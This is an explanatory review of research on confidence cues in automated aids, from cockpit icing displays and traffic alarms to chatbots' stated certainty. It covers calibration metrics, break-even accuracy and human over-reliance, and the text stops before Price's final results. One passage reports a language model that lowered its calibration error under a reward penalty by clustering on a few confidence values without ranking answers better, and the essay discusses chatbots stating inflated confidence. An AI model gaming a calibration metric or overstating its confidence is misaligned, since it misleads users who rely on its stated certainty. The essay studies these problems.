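# Whether a miscalibrated confidence cue is worse than no cue, from cockpit automation to chatbots

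## What a confidence cue is and how it can be wrong

A confidence cue is a statement of how likely a piece of advice is to be right. It can be a number, a label or a few words. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigator. The accuracy of its directions depends on the satellite signals and the maps, so a percentage for signal strength beside the route would let the driver judge how far to trust it. A chatbot's "90% sure" or "I think" serves the same purpose. People can then rely on the advice when it is probably right and check it when it probably isn't.

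The cue can itself be wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers a tax question and says it is "95% sure", but its answers to questions of that kind are right 80% of the time. Many users would take advice they knew was right 80% of the time, but these users are told 95%. Would they be better off if the chatbot gave no number?

That depends on what exactly is wrong, and on what "without the number" means. Studies of automated aids differ on both.

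### Wrong advice and wrong cues

Three separate things can be wrong in the tax example: the advice, the stated overall reliability, and the confidence cue. The advice is wrong if the chatbot gives the wrong filing deadline. The stated overall reliability is a single figure for the share of all an aid's advice that is right, and it is wrong if a company advertises 90% when its customers get 80%. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers usually measure accuracy on test data, and real use may be different. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how well laypeople understand that difference. The confidence cue is the "95% sure" on this one answer.

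Confidence cues serve a different purpose from overall reliability figures. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) point out in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's overall accuracy gives little insight into whether any single prediction is correct. In their experiment, people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The researchers told them the model's overall accuracy at the start and then showed a confidence score with each prediction.

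A confidence cue can be accurate even when the advice is wrong. If an aid marks an answer "60%" and the answer turns out to be wrong, the cue may still be good, since four in ten such answers should be wrong. An answer marked "95%" can also be right even though the cue is badly inflated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that the match between confidence and accuracy is a property of a whole population of answers. One answer can't reveal a bad cue unless the aid claimed 100% and was wrong. Users who see a chatbot's errors one at a time therefore have little chance of noticing that its confidence is miscalibrated.

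The language model behind a chatbot assigns a probability to each word it produces, which is one measure of its confidence. Engineers can get another by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. Ordinary users see only verbalized confidence, the confidence cue that the model itself writes out.

A cue in words can also mislead because the reader has to turn the words back into a likelihood. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite studies in which people took or used "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Numbers are less ambiguous, but speakers round them, and "65%" may imply more precision than anyone has.

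### Ten answers and five cues

Suppose the chatbot answers ten questions, five easy and five hard. It gets all five easy questions right and three of the hard ones, so eight of its ten answers are right. Here are five cues the chatbot could have put on those answers.

| Cue on the easy five (all right) | Cue on the hard five (three right) | Expected calibration error | Right–wrong pairs in the correct order |
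|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 15 points | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 0 | 81% |
| 100% | 90% | 15 points | 81% |
| 85% | 75% | 15 points | 81% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often advice given at that confidence is right. In the usual example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The flat 95% in the top row is overconfident because it is higher than the actual rate of being right. A flat 70% would be underconfident.

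Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts the mismatch into one figure. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that is right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For the cue that reads 100% and 90%, the gap is zero on the easy half and 30 points on the hard half, so the average gap is 15 points.

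The bottom row shows two weaknesses of ECE. The cue's average confidence is 80%, the same as the chatbot's accuracy, but its ECE is as bad as the flat 95% cue's because it is 15 points too low on the easy questions and 15 points too high on the hard ones. ECE ignores direction, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, so an error of 15 points may be overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. If every answer between 50% and 100% goes into one group, the bottom row's error falls to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify how they choose these groups.

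Resolution is how much actual accuracy differs between advice marked with different confidence levels. The flat 80% has none because it has only one level. The cue that reads 100% and 60% separates answers that are always right from answers that are right three times in five. The cue that reads 100% and 90% separates them just as well, because resolution depends on how the cue sorts the answers, not on the numbers it assigns. A common measure squares each group's distance from the overall accuracy and averages the results. Here both groups are 20 points from 80%, which gives 0.04.

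The last column of the table measures something close to this, namely ranking. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random. How often does the right one carry the higher confidence? *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out the convention that a tie counts as half. Eight right and two wrong answers make sixteen pairs. A cue that rates the easy five higher gets ten pairs in order and ties on six, for a score of 13 out of 16. A flat cue ties on all sixteen and scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. (Ranking has a direction and resolution does not. A cue that put 60% on the easy answers and 100% on the hard ones would sort them just as sharply, and rank them backwards.)

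So the flat 80% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one answer from another, because it only repeats the overall reliability for all ten answers. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives an extreme comparison, in which an oracle that puts 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one has an ECE of zero, and so does a constant cue like this one. ECE can even score the constant cue better than an honest one. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the average scores at least as well as honest prediction on the calibration measures then known.

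The cue that reads 100% and 90% has the opposite fault. A face-value user, who treats the stated confidence as the true probability that the advice is right, would accept all ten answers without suspecting the hard ones. A user who had learned from experience that "90%" means "check this" could do well with it. This fault is also easier to repair than that of a flat 80%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that forecasters can always use statistics to correct calibration (which they call "reliability"), but that no such correction improves resolution. Relabelling every 90% as 60% would turn this cue into the good one in the third row, but no relabelling would do that for the flat 80%.

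This happens outside toy examples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with a reward that penalised the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. The model's ECE fell, but it got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because it had only shifted between a few confidence values it used often. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares verbalized confidence, after recalibration, with agreement among repeated answers on the same 842 questions. The models were small and answered only 28% of the questions correctly. Verbalized confidence had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Its ECE was low because it stayed near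 the average. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a cue will help people make decisions.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A confidence cue helps or harms through what people do with the advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the terms this way. Other studies use "misuse" and "disuse" to mean much the same.

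Some researchers count over-reliance more narrowly. In the scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, people answer before they see the advice, and over-reliance means switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Accepting wrong advice when already wrong doesn't count. This choice affects the numbers a good deal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that wrong advice misled people on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right, and that they missed 3.9% of the chances to be helped. Neither figure measures how often people accepted wrong advice overall.

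An overconfident cue should push people towards over-reliance and an underconfident one towards under-reliance. But a change that makes people follow advice more often reduces under-reliance while increasing over-reliance, and if the aid is usually right, the total improves even though people are no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an example in which the aid was right on 75% of trials. As people received more detailed advice and explanations, the share of trials on which they responded appropriately (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, entirely because they followed the advice more often. Across the experiment, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a fairly small difference, and they would have scored 75% by accepting everything. If scores improve after someone adds a confidence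 cue, the reason may again be that people are following more of the advice.

### Worse than which nothing?

"Worse than nothing" needs a baseline, and the literature has three.

The no-advice baseline is people working without the aid. The best-known cockpit result uses this baseline. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* found that pilots whose aid gave inaccurate information about icing did worse than pilots with no aid. The error was in the information itself, not in a statement of confidence in it.

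In the no-cue baseline, people get the aid's advice without a confidence cue. Comparing a cue with this baseline is the most direct way to test it, but researchers have not always done so. Price criticised earlier work for lacking such a control group and included one. Price found no difference in trust or performance between people who saw a confidence display and people who didn't.

In the overall-reliability baseline, people get the advice and know only how reliable the aid is overall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) used this baseline in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, when they compared pilots who saw continually updated confidence with pilots who knew a single overall figure. Comparing a cue with this baseline tests whether case-by-case information adds anything to the average, so a cue that shows 80% in every case adds nothing.

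The last two are separate because people also respond to an overall figure, so a group that has heard one can't be treated as a group that has heard nothing. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that telling people the machine's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was 50%.

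In the tax example, the cue's effect depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose two users take the cue at face value and go with whichever answer seems more likely to be right, their own or the chatbot's. An accountant who is right 90% of the time alone sees "95% sure", defers every time and drops to 80%. That is ten points worse than working without the chatbot. It is also ten points worse than knowing the chatbot's overall reliability, because an accountant who knew it was 80% would have ignored the advice. Compared with advice that carries no cue, the result depends on what the accountant already assumed. One who thought chatbots were almost never wrong would have deferred anyway, so the number did no extra damage. A layperson who is right 60% of the time alone scores 80% with the same inflated cue, twenty points better than with no advice and exactly as well as with the true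 overall figure. The break-even point, meaning the accuracy or calibration at which an aid or a cue neither helps nor harms on balance, therefore depends on both the baseline and the user's own skill.

A miscalibrated cue that beats one baseline may not beat another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people guess which city a photo came from, then showed them a suggestion with a confidence score and let them answer again. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, but one group saw scores that averaged 80%. That group still improved on its first answers by about seven points, so advice with an overconfident cue beat no advice. The experiment could not show whether the same people would have gained more from the same advice without a score, because every group saw one.

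## What the cockpit icing experiments found

The pilots who did worse with inaccurate information than with no aid took part in Smart Icing Systems, a research programme that the University of Illinois ran around 2000, mainly with NASA money. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the plan to build a system that detects ice from the way an aircraft flies and helps the crew respond. Two simulator experiments tested how pilots would use such an aid. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied the effects of accurate and inaccurate information, and McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied what changes when pilots can also see how confident the aid is.

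### Two kinds of ice

Ice on the wing disturbs the airflow that holds the aircraft up. The wing can then stall, or abruptly lose lift, at a speed the pilot thinks is safe. If the airflow breaks down near the ailerons, the hinged panels that bank the aircraft, the aircraft may roll without warning. The pilot recovers by pushing the nose down and gaining speed.

Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that normally pushes the tail down and keeps the nose up. When this happens, often just after the pilot lowers the flaps to land, the nose drops by itself. To recover, the pilot has to pull back and raise the flaps. A pilot who mistakes this for a wing stall will push forward and make it worse, and one who makes the opposite mistake will pull back on a wing that is already close to stalling.

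Ordinary training gives pilots little protection against icing-induced rolls. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study for NASA in which 40 newly hired airline pilots flew a simulated version of a 1994 accident near Roselawn, Indiana, where an airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions. Fewer than half recovered, and pushing the nose down was a main factor in the recoveries. The pilots seemed to follow their training for steep banks and stalls, but they left out the actions that only an icing-induced roll requires.

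It is also hard to see which kind of ice an aircraft has. The Illinois programme sent questionnaires to 6,407 regional airline pilots and got 386 back. Of those who replied, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they look only if they already suspect ice. The most severe encounters the respondents described came on suddenly and got worse fast.

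The planned aid would have used the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. A neural network would have compared the aircraft's behaviour with that of an ice-free one and estimated how much ice had degraded its performance. Such an estimate can be wrong; Bragg and colleagues found, for example, that downdraughts in atmospheric waves 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest can slow an aircraft in much the same way as ice.

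### What wrong information did to pilots

Sarter and Schroeder randomly divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that moved and shook to reproduce the buffeting that ice causes. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do about it.

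The experimenters set the information to be right 70% of the time, so that figure doesn't measure how well the neural network worked. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

With accurate information, both aided groups handled the ice better than the unaided pilots, and with inaccurate information both did worse. Bragg and colleagues illustrate this with the frequency of stalls:

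| Information the pilots had | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None (no aid) | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls in every 100 approaches. Inaccurate information added about 59.

Bragg and colleagues offer these rates as an example and don't identify the display, so the rates could belong to the status group, the command group or both. They also don't specify which approaches went into each rate.

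The 88.89% stall rate with wrong information is eight ninths. It could come from as few as nine approaches, if each of the nine pilots in a group flew one approach with wrong information and eight of them stalled, or it could come from many more. The 30.00% stall rate for unaided pilots equals 54 stalls in 180 approaches, the total flown by the nine unaided pilots. No whole number of stalls in their 144 approaches with ice gives 30.00%, so the unaided rate probably includes the approaches without ice, on which a stall was presumably less likely.

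### How accurate the aid would have to be

Bragg and colleagues do not combine the three rates into an overall result for the aid, but a rough calculation is possible. If the aid is right on 70 of 100 approaches, the rates in the table imply about 12.7 stalls with accurate information and 26.7 with inaccurate information. The total is about 39, compared with 30 for pilots with no aid. On these figures, the aid did more harm than good even though it was usually right.

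For an aid that is right with probability p, the expected stall rate is

stall rate = p × 18.08% + (1 − p) × 88.89%

Setting this equal to the unaided 30% gives the break-even point:

p = (88.89 − 30.00) ÷ (88.89 − 18.08) = 58.89 ÷ 70.81 ≈ 83%

The break-even point is high because a piece of wrong information does about five times as much harm as a correct piece does good. To break even, the aid has to be right about five times for every time it is wrong, or about 83% of the time. That is well above the 70% that people often quote as a rule of thumb for imperfect aids. An aid that was right 90% of the time would lower the stall rate to about 25%.

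The 83% break-even point depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the three stall rates cover comparable approaches. If all 54 unaided stalls happened on approaches with ice, the unaided rate on those approaches was 37.5%. If the two aided rates also cover only approaches with ice, the break-even point falls to about 73%, and the 70% aid is only slightly worse than no aid (39% against 37.5%). The harm from wrong information is much clearer than any net harm from the aid.

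The calculation also assumes that pilots would respond the same way to a more accurate aid. They would probably trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. That would barely change the break-even point, because pilots with inaccurate information already stalled nearly nine times in ten. Even if every wrong message led to a stall, the break-even point would rise only to 85%. Greater trust might also help pilots act sooner on accurate information, which would lower the break-even point.

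Two further assumptions are that all stalls are equally bad and that the aid's mistakes fall on approaches of ordinary difficulty. A real aid might be wrong mostly when the signs of ice are ambiguous. Unaided pilots would do badly on those approaches too, so the aid's mistakes would make less difference.

### Why a wrong instruction costs more than a wrong diagnosis

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially costly with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

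An example helps explain the difference between the displays. Suppose the aid reports wing ice when the ice is actually on the tailplane. A pilot with a status display sees "wing" and still has to work out what to do. If the nose has just dropped by itself after the flaps went down, the pilot may notice that this doesn't look like wing ice. A pilot with a command display sees an instruction to lower the nose, with no diagnosis to check against the aircraft's behavior, and can follow it without forming one. An unfamiliar condition also removes this check, because a pilot who doesn't know what tailplane ice feels like can't tell that the diagnosis is wrong.

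Skipping the diagnosis also saves time, which makes a command display useful when it is right. Bragg and colleagues therefore suggest a command display when the pilot must react at once, as in a stall, even if some of the actions will be wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or when there is time to think. This advice is not much help with icing, where a stall is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal. Sarter and Schroeder lean further towards status displays, which they suggest may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

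The idea has spread beyond aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research on people's tendency to rely too much on automation, with a focus on healthcare. It lists design features that can reduce this tendency, which include giving information instead of a recommendation and attaching updated confidence levels to the advice, the remedy tried in the second icing experiment.

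### Showing pilots the aid's confidence

Bragg and colleagues had already included a panel for "continuously updated" reliability in their cockpit design, and they listed over-reliance first among the topics for future human-factors research. McGuirl and Sarter then tested a display of this kind with two groups of 15 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice.

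According to Price, one group ("fixed") was told only that the aid was 70% reliable. The other ("updated") saw the aid's confidence for the current approach and the previous four.

The updated group had significantly fewer stalls from icing. These pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the fixed group made about twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially under a heavy workload.

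The reversals matter because wing ice and tailplane ice require opposite responses. A pilot who has pushed the nose down in a tailplane stall can still recover by quickly pulling it up. But pilots who believe the aid's diagnosis may push harder, thinking they haven't done enough. A low confidence reading gives them a reason to doubt the diagnosis instead.

The stall rates from the 2001 experiment give a rough idea of how much a cue with good resolution could be worth. Imagine that the 70% aid is really right 95% of the time on half the approaches and 45% of the time on the other half, and that an accurate cue marks which half is which. A pilot who follows the aid only when its confidence is 95%, and otherwise flies as if there were no aid, would stall on about 26% of approaches. Always following the aid gives 39% and never following it gives 30%. So an aid that does harm when pilots follow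 it every time could help them once they know when to ignore it. (This assumes that pilots really can ignore advice they have seen, which is optimistic.)

The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, which is surprising because the fixed group had been told the overall figure at the start. Perhaps pilots in the fixed group gave more weight to their own experience of the aid than to that figure, and a few memorable failures or a run of good advice skewed their estimates. Telling pilots the aid's reliability once did not ensure that they remembered or believed it.

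The experiment leaves some doubt about why the updated display worked. Pilots using it saw a short history as well as the current confidence, and the history may have helped by itself. The experiment also lacked a no-cue baseline and a no-advice baseline, so it can't show whether the confidence cue was better than no cue or whether the aid was worth having. The 30% unaided stall rate from 2001 can't serve as a baseline, because the pilots and the set of approaches were different.

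The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once in each session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display demanded no extra attention. Price questions this too, because a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

Later studies have not always found the same benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people used an aid more accurately when they had information about how it worked, but not when they had information about its confidence. The paper had argued that confidence information should help, because advice is more worth checking when the aid's confidence is low. Price's own experiment, on choosing prescription drug plans, found no benefit from a confidence display either. Unlike people choosing a drug plan, pilots recovering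 an aircraft get fast feedback through the controls when they make a wrong decision. The cue may have helped the pilots because they could combine it with what they felt the aircraft doing.

### Did anyone test a misleading cue?

Neither icing experiment showed that pilots with a bad confidence display do worse than pilots with none. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots given wrong advice did worse than pilots given no advice, but they did not vary confidence. In the 2006 experiment, pilots who saw a confidence display did better than pilots who were told only the system's overall reliability.

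The 2006 experiment had no group with a deliberately misleading cue. McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence, in words that Price quotes, as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", so a cue that fit this definition would be well calibrated. It is less certain how closely the display met that standard. Price describes the way they set the confidence levels as "less clearly defined" than in a later experiment, and doesn't report how often the advice was right at each level. The fewer stalls and better estimates suggest that the cue carried real information, since a display unrelated to the aid's accuracy would have been unlikely to produce them. These results are evidence that the cue had resolution, but they don't show that it was well calibrated.

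Price thought it was worth testing what people do when an aid is highly confident and wrong. Even a well-calibrated cue can be highly confident and wrong, so an experimenter studying the effect of overconfidence would have to give one group confidence levels that are too high across many decisions, and another group the same advice with accurate levels or no cue.

The later experiment that Price had in mind does include decisions without an aid. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 undergraduates look for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. On most trials the students then saw the aid's confidence that a target was present, given as 75%, 50% or 25%. On the rest they got no advice. The ratings were accurate, because a target was present on exactly 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding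 trials.

Even so, the 75% rating led the students to report more targets that weren't there. When a clear image contained no target, they reported one 63% of the time after a 75% rating, compared with 36% with no aid. With poor images, the figures were 81% and 57%. Spain and Bliss call this a cost of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias.

The rise in false alarms doesn't show that the cue made the students' decisions worse overall. People who have good reason to expect a target should report one more often, and they will then raise more false alarms on the images that have none. The averages in the paper allow a rough check of overall accuracy. After a 75% rating on clear images, the students reported a target on 18.4 of 24 trials. About 3.8 of those reports were false alarms, so they found about 14.6 of the 18 real targets and were right on roughly 70% of all trials. After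 a 50% rating, which gave no information about whether a target was there, they were right on about 62%. They would have reached 75% by answering "target" every time the rating was 75%.

Price objects that confidence and accuracy always rose and fell together in this experiment, so it can't show what people do when the two diverge. It shares this gap with the 2006 icing study, although it did compare a confidence cue with a no-advice baseline.

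## How accurate alarms, decision aids and robots must be to help

The icing aid's break-even point was somewhere between 73% and 83%, depending on which approaches the stall rates cover. That range applies to one aid in one emergency. Researchers have pooled experiments on many kinds of aid to look for a more general figure.

### The 70% rule

The usual rule of thumb is that diagnostic automation must be more than about 70% reliable to help. Diagnostic automation is any aid that judges what is going on, such as an alarm that sounds when it detects a fault. The rule comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which collected 20 studies in which such aids made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon plotted how much better or worse people did with each aid than without it against the aid's overall reliability. A straight line through the points crossed from harm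 to benefit at about 70% reliability.

Performance depended more on the aid's reliability when people had a heavy workload. Busy people have less time to look at the raw evidence, so they rely more on the aid.

The 70% figure is an approximate average over very different tasks. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75%. They also note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

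The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted an accuracy threshold because it was modernising its air traffic control system, which includes a "conflict probe", software that warns controllers when aircraft are likely to come too close to each other. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, sought to establish whether there was any valid criterion for how accurate the probe had to be. They combined a meta-analysis of research on automation reliability with an analysis of the probe itself. They suggested studying other measures of accuracy too, including positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true.

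When the danger is rare, an alarm can have high overall reliability but low positive predictive value. Suppose one in every 100 pairs of aircraft is heading for a conflict, and a probe judges 90% of the conflicts and 90% of the harmless pairs correctly. Its reliability is 90%, well above the threshold. But in 10,000 pairs it raises 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only one alarm in 12 is true. A probe that never raised an alarm would be 99% reliable but would miss every conflict.

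### Why the threshold moves

The icing calculation works for any aid. Call people's success rate without the aid *u*, their success rate when the aid is right *r*, and their success rate when it is wrong *w*. The aid breaks even when its reliability is

p = (u − w) ÷ (r − w)

If people always follow the aid, *r* is 100% and *w* is zero, so the break-even point is *u*, their own success rate. This is why deferring to the chatbot hurt the accountant in the tax example but helped the layperson. The pooled 70% therefore probably depends partly on how hard the experimenters made their tasks.

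An aid can be less accurate and still help if people have a chance to check its advice, because they can then succeed when it is wrong. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, always accepts good advice, and still succeeds half the time when the advice is bad, the aid's break-even accuracy drops from 70% to 40%.

Price's experiment on prescription drug plans shows that people who can check an aid's suggestions can be right much more often than the aid. On one set of trials, the aid's suggestions were right 25% of the time, but people who saw its confidence chose the right plan 59% of the time. A table on the screen contained all the facts they needed, and anyone who rejected the suggestion could choose from four other plans. In pilot tests, people ran out of time when they tried the task without the aid. So the aid may have helped even at 25% accuracy, although Price had no unaided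 group to confirm it.

The kind of mistake an alert makes matters too. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. In both experiments they had an alert that was 75% reliable. The plain version of the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

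Pilots did much better with the second alert, which missed few conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe measured how well pilots could tell conflicts from harmless traffic with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), where guessing scores zero. The pilots averaged 3.38 with the second alert and 1.89 with the first. Their tracking error was also about 11% lower with the second, probably because they didn't have to check the traffic display while the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the increase in d′, and different pilots took part in the two experiments. They also warn against accepting many more false alarms to reduce misses, since people start to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Still, a single reliability threshold seems unlikely to cover both alerts.

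### Alarms with more than two levels

A plain alarm is either on or off, however likely the problem is. A likelihood alarm adds at least one level in between, such as "possible" below "probable", which makes it a coarse confidence cue. In principle, people can respond immediately to a "probable" warning and finish what they are doing before they check a "possible" one.

Early results were encouraging. Wickens and Colcombe summarise a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which people responded to alarms while doing a tracking task. The likelihood alarm did not affect their tracking, but it helped them respond to the alarms when the tracking was hard. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that likelihood information made people more accurate at a search task, though their participants had no other task at the same time.

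Wickens and Colcombe's pilots used both a plain alert and a three-level one. The plain alert turned the border of the traffic display red or played the words "conflict conflict". The three-level alert added an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" for aircraft that would pass just inside or outside the three-mile limit.

The extra alert level did not help overall. In the first experiment, it did not generally change how quickly or accurately pilots detected conflicts, and their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. They responded faster with it when tracking was easy but slower when tracking was hard, roughly the opposite of what Sorkin and colleagues had found. In the second experiment, pilots with the three-level alert detected conflicts less accurately when tracking was hard.

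The event counts that Wickens and Colcombe report suggest why. The table shows how often each signal went with a real conflict.

| Signal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alert: alarm | 78% | 72% |
| Plain alert: silence | 29% | 18% |
| Three-level alert: "conflict" | 81% | 71% |
| Three-level alert: "traffic" | 48% | 50% |
| Three-level alert: silence | 28% | 14% |

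A pilot who heard "conflict" from the three-level alert had hardly any more reason to believe it than a pilot who heard the plain alarm. At the middle level, a conflict was about as likely as not. Resolution, calculated here for the chance of a conflict, was slightly lower with three levels than with two (0.053 against 0.058 in the first experiment, and 0.055 against 0.059 in the second). The third level therefore gave these pilots another signal to interpret but no extra information. This makes the experiments weak evidence against likelihood alarms that do sort dangers better than a plain alarm.

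Interpreting a graded cue also takes attention. In another experiment, Price showed 29 people displays that read 25%, 50% or 75%, in 11 formats that included numbers, bars, colours and cartoon faces, and asked them to press a key for the level. When they also had to play a block-matching game, they became less accurate with eight of the 11 formats. A pilot in difficulty has more to do than these participants did, and must also decide what the number means for the next action.

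### Confidence in each case

A percentage can carry more information than three levels if the aid has that information. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, tested how much people's judgments improve as such a percentage becomes more accurate. Participants saw flight routes on weather-radar images and judged whether a route was safe, or which of two routes was safer. Three groups also saw the probability that the route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Parmar could control the accuracy of these probabilities because they were based on past storms with known outcomes. The least accurate matched what meteorologists could already achieve, and the most accurate would probably require major advances.

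Parmar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants stated how confident they were in each decision, which gave them their own Brier scores. The results come from 324 students. Pilots also took part, but there were only 21, and two of them were in the group without the aid.

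| Accuracy of the aid | Aid's Brier score | Users' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (radar only) | – | 0.24 |
| Current forecasting | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| High | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With radar alone, the students' confidence was little more useful than a constant 50%. All three aids improved on that, though the least accurate did so only slightly. This fits the formula above, because an aid can't make people much worse if they already do badly alone. Parmar still judged the performance of students with the least accurate aid unacceptable in absolute terms.

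The students also left much of the aid's information unused. On trials with a single route, anyone who adopted the aid's probability would have matched its Brier score. The gap between users and aid was 0.04 with the least accurate version and 0.10 with the most accurate, so users left more information unused when the aid was better. Practice with feedback narrowed the gap. Between the training trials and the later test, users' scores improved from 0.18 to 0.12 with the best aid, but only from 0.25 to 0.22 with the worst. Because the Brier score combines calibration and resolution, the experiment can't separate their effects.

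*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people wasted even more of the help an aid offered. The aid gave yes-or-no judgments and estimated its certainty in each. Its d′ was 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if misses and false alarms are equally common. People who used it did little better than they would have with the least efficient ways of combining two opinions, while pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently. An aid can therefore give a confidence cue and be far more accurate than any plausible threshold for being helpful, yet still add much less than it could.

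How much a confidence rating sways people also depends on what they believe about its source. In the radar-image experiment described earlier, Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete. Both groups saw the same confidence ratings. When the images were poor and the rating was 75%, students who were told the aid was advanced reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials, compared with about 18 for those told it was obsolete. At a rating of 50%, the difference was larger, at about 16 trials compared with 13. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. People can therefore give an accurate rating too much or too little weight.

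People using a robot often have to decide when to take over. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues had people drive a robot remotely while its reliability dropped at different points in the run. Some drivers saw an indicator of the robot's confidence, which changed how they divided the driving between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted the robot. Asking people whether they trust a robot may therefore miss the effect of a confidence display. Parmar ran into a similar problem, since students' trust ratings followed their performance only when the aid was highly accurate. In *Robot Confidence and Trust Alignment* (2013), Kaniarasu and colleagues describe ways to measure how closely a driver's trust follows the robot's performance from moment to moment. Average trust can look reasonable even if the driver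 trusts the robot too much while it is failing and too little the rest of the time. Neither robot study was designed to find a break-even accuracy.

### A confidence display that was wrong on purpose

Automation researchers have rarely shown people a deliberately inaccurate confidence display. Price did so in the drug-plan experiment, which also included a group with no display.

The 100 participants were aged 18 to 27, and each completed 60 trials. On every trial they saw a table of 15 plans, a question stating the requirements for the plan, and the aid's suggestion. They had 45 seconds to agree, disagree, or "peek" at some alternatives before deciding, and afterwards they learned whether their choice was correct. Eighty participants also saw the aid's confidence, given as 25%, 50% or 75%, and the other 20 did not.

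In one block of 30 trials, the aid was right about as often as the display indicated. In the other, it was right 67% of the time at every displayed confidence level, so the display had no resolution. Its three levels understated the aid's accuracy by 42 points, understated it by 17 and overstated it by 8, for an expected calibration error of about 22 points. Participants knew they were using two systems, but not how the systems differed.

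Averaging Price's results over the three levels gives the share of plans that people chose correctly:

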